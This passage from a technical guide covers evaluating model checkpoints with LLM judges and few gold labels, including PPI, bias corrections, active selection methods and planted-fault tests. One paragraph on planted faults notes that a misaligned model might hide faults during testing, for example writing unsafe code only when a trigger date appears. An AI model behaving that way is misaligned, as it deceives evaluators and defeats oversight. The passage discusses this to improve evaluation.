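In Arawjo's simulations, the judge saved a useful number of labels once $\rho^2$ reached about 0.4, where the gain was roughly 50%. Below about 0.2, the judge was hardly worth using. Arawjo recommends at least 30 gold labels per candidate and gives no results with fewer than 15. By the calculation above, 30 labels would be enough to detect only very large differences.

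The correction works only if the labelled answers are a random sample. If people label the answers that look most interesting, the developer learns the judge's error only on those. For paired comparisons, every candidate needs gold labels on the same questions. The developer must also tune the judge's instructions on other data, because a judge tuned to fit the labelled answers will appear more accurate on them than it is on other answers.

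Many researchers instead check that a judge agrees well with people and then analyse its uncorrected marks. Arawjo found that this can be least safe when agreement is high. For numerical scores, false positives were most common at levels of agreement that researchers call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no marks, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) produced false positives in about 37% of tests, when the rate should have been 5%. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge makes little random error.

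Arawjo illustrates the correction with synthetic data on an assistant that gives feedback after practice job interviews. New instructions shorten the feedback and improve its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favors longer feedback by almost the same amount. On 60 sessions, the judge's scores for the two versions differ by only −0.08 points (−1.15 to +0.98). With 15 gold labels for each version, PPI estimates an improvement of 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32). The judge and the person had an agreement of 0.83 on a standard measure, which would not have revealed the bias.

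### Reusing a bias estimate for new candidates

Labelling every new checkpoint is expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge's errors once and apply the result to later candidates. The *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, from epidemiology, makes this possible if the judge's error rates stay the same. Let $q_1$ be the share of good answers the judge accepts, $q_0$ the share of bad answers it rejects, and $\hat p$ the share of all answers it accepts. The corrected score is

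$$\hat q = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The denominator, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to quality.

Correcting every candidate's score with the same error rates does not help in choosing between them, because for any judge better than chance the corrected score rises with $\hat p$, so the order stays the same. It can also make a false lead look larger. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of good answers from both medical checkpoints but wrongly accepts 27% of C's bad answers and 47% of D's. If the developer measures the error rates on C and applies them to both, C gets its correct score of 72, but D gets 76 instead of 67. The correction widens D's false lead from 3 points to 4.4 because it divides the lead by J, which is 0.68 here.

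Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same effect with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
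| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ put the right model ahead but greatly overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its interval. A clear difference shows that the models should not share an estimate, but a small one is not enough to justify sharing. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, yet using the same error rates for both models still produced a confident lead for the wrong one.

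A bias estimate may also be wrong for a new mix of questions. Suppose a judge overrates a checkpoint by 10 points on questions about medicines and underrates it by 10 points on questions about diet. These biases cancel out in an audit with equal numbers of both, but if 80% of patients' questions are about medicines and the rest are about diet, the judge overrates the checkpoint by 6 points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar produced the same cancellation in artificial data with three groups of inputs, where confidence looked nearly correct overall but was wrong in two of the groups.

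Past audits can still help developers estimate how much of a candidate's lead is real. If quality has varied across candidates with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's bias with a standard deviation of 1.5, the developer can expect 64% of a noise-free lead to reflect a difference in quality. This estimate does not identify which candidates the judge overrates, and it becomes too optimistic if developers start training on the judge's scores.

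### Letting the candidates decide which examples to label

Instead of labelling random examples, a developer can label those that best distinguish the candidates. Researchers call this *active model selection*.

A method called ModelSelector starts by giving each candidate the same probability of being the best. After each gold label, it multiplies the probability of every candidate that was right by $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the factor is 1.5. Suppose two candidates differ in correctness on ten labelled examples, and one is right on seven of them. Its probability is then $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$ times as high as the other's, or about 84% if there are no other candidates. Labels for examples that both got right or both got wrong don't change this ratio.

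CODA, the method that *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* proposes, also learns from agreement between the candidates:

1. For each example, it adds up the probabilities that all the candidates give to each class, and uses the class with the highest total as a provisional label.
2. From these labels it estimates a *confusion matrix* for each candidate, a table of how often the candidate predicts one class when another is correct. It uses these tables to calculate each candidate's probability of being the most accurate.
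3. It asks an expert to label the example expected to reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate most.
4. It updates the tables with the expert's label and repeats the process.

In tests on 26 tasks with over 3,500 models, CODA had the lowest total regret, summed after each of the first 100 labels, on 18 tasks. In more than half of the tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best.

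CODA did worse than random labelling on four tasks. The two worst were CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are grammatical, and CivilComments, where they detect toxic comments. CODA's total regret was 6.1 times that of random labelling on CoLA and 2.3 times on CivilComments. In both tasks one class was much more common than the other, but CODA estimated a more even split. On CoLA, it ended up choosing a model that gave the same answer to every sentence.

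Lin and colleagues independently tested these methods on their pools of image classification programs. With at most 25 gold labels, active selection had much lower regret than the label-free scores. Random labelling also did very well and had the lowest average regret on the human-designed programs, but its results varied more between repeats. The standard deviation of its final regret was 3.8 points, compared with 1.7 for ModelSelector, while CODA gives the same result every time.

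More labels did not always make the choice safer. In one pool for the eye disease task, CODA and ModelSelector both found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, but after 40 labels both switched to a program with 30% worse accuracy. Most of the eye images show no disease, and this imbalance between classes may have contributed, as it did on CoLA.

Actively chosen examples are not a random sample, so a developer cannot use them directly to estimate bias or accuracy. A sensible approach is to use some labels for active selection and keep a separate random set of labeled examples for comparing the final choice with a reference model.

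### Checks that need few or no gold labels

A developer with very few gold labels can still look for signs that a criterion is biased. Each of the following checks can expose some errors, but none can show that a criterion is unbiased.

A second criterion on the same scale can reveal bias. If noise has been removed and the two criteria still disagree about how far one checkpoint is ahead of another, the difference must come from their biases. Suppose the judge puts checkpoint D 3 points ahead of C and the second criterion puts D 4 points behind. The 7-point gap means that at least one criterion has a bias of 3.5 points or more in comparing C and D, but it doesn't show which one. If the criteria agree, they may still share an error.

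The second criterion is more informative if it is likely to make different mistakes from the first. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proposes measuring how strongly a model's predictions depend on the particular training sample. In the simplest version, the developer splits the data in half, trains a model on each half with the same setting, and counts how often the two models disagree on unlabelled inputs. In tests on 15 datasets with noisy labels, using models flexible enough to fit their training data, choosing the setting with the least disagreement had 60% less regret than choosing by accuracy on held-out noisy labels. The score fails for models that are too simple, since a model that gives the same answer for every input shows no disagreement between the two halves. It can also fail when the training labels are wrong mainly in one direction, because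 both models then learn the same mistake.

**Sorting by nuisance features.** A *nuisance feature* is a property, such as length, that may affect the score without affecting quality. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of short answers and 85% of long ones, whichever checkpoint wrote them. If 60% of checkpoint C's answers are short but only 40% of checkpoint D's are, C scores 76% and D scores 79%. Comparing only answers of similar length would remove D's lead.

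This would show that the lead comes from length, but not that it is bias, because the longer answers may be better. The developer can test for bias by lengthening C's answers without adding information and scoring them again. If the score rises, the increase is bias, as long as the rewriting didn't change the quality. However, the developer can only sort by features they have thought of. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method doesn't have this limit, but it only works where correct answers are available.

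A developer can test a judge by planting a fault in a copy of a checkpoint, for example by fine-tuning the copy to leave out a necessary warning in 20% of its answers. If the fine-tuning changes nothing else, the copy is worse than the original, so the developer doesn't need gold labels to know which should score higher. A judge that scores them equally has failed to detect the fault. Repeating the test with the fault in 5%, 10% and 50% of answers shows how common it must be before the judge detects it.

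Passing such a test is weak evidence about other faults. Even for planted faults, a method that detects ten faulty copies out of ten could have a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Faults that arise naturally may be subtler, and a misaligned model might hide its faults during a test. For example, a model that writes unsafe code only when a certain date appears in the prompt would pass every test that lacks the date. A developer can plant this fault too, but only after suspecting that it might occur.

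**Controls.** The developer can also score models that are known to be poor, such as the model before training or one that gives the same answer to everything. If one of them ranks near the top, the criterion is unsuitable for these candidates. Users could have caught this problem with source accuracy, which ranked the unadapted starting model first on some of Musgrave and colleagues' tasks. The check takes very little work, but a criterion that rejects obviously bad models may still fail to rank good ones. The developer can also score two separate sets of answers from the same checkpoint, where any difference must be noise.

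### Errors in the gold labels

People who provide gold labels also make mistakes. As with weak labels, random mistakes don't change the order of the candidates on average, but they shrink the measured differences between them. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a true difference of 5 points appears as 4, so the developer needs more labels to detect it.

Errors that favour one candidate are more serious. Suppose the panel of doctors is also impressed by D's confident style and overrates D by 6 points. D then gets 73 and C gets 72, so the measured regret is zero, and the judge's bias in favour of D appears to be 2 points instead of 8. More labels from the same doctors would give the same result, because the proof that scores cannot separate quality from bias also applies to gold labels.

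The developer can prevent some of these errors by hiding from the doctors which checkpoint wrote each answer and how the judge marked it. Having two doctors mark each answer reveals mistakes that they don't share. To look for shared mistakes, the developer can have a small random sample of answers checked more thoroughly, for example against patients' later diagnoses. The formula for prediction-powered inference then applies again, with the doctors' marks in place of the judge's and the later diagnoses as the gold labels.
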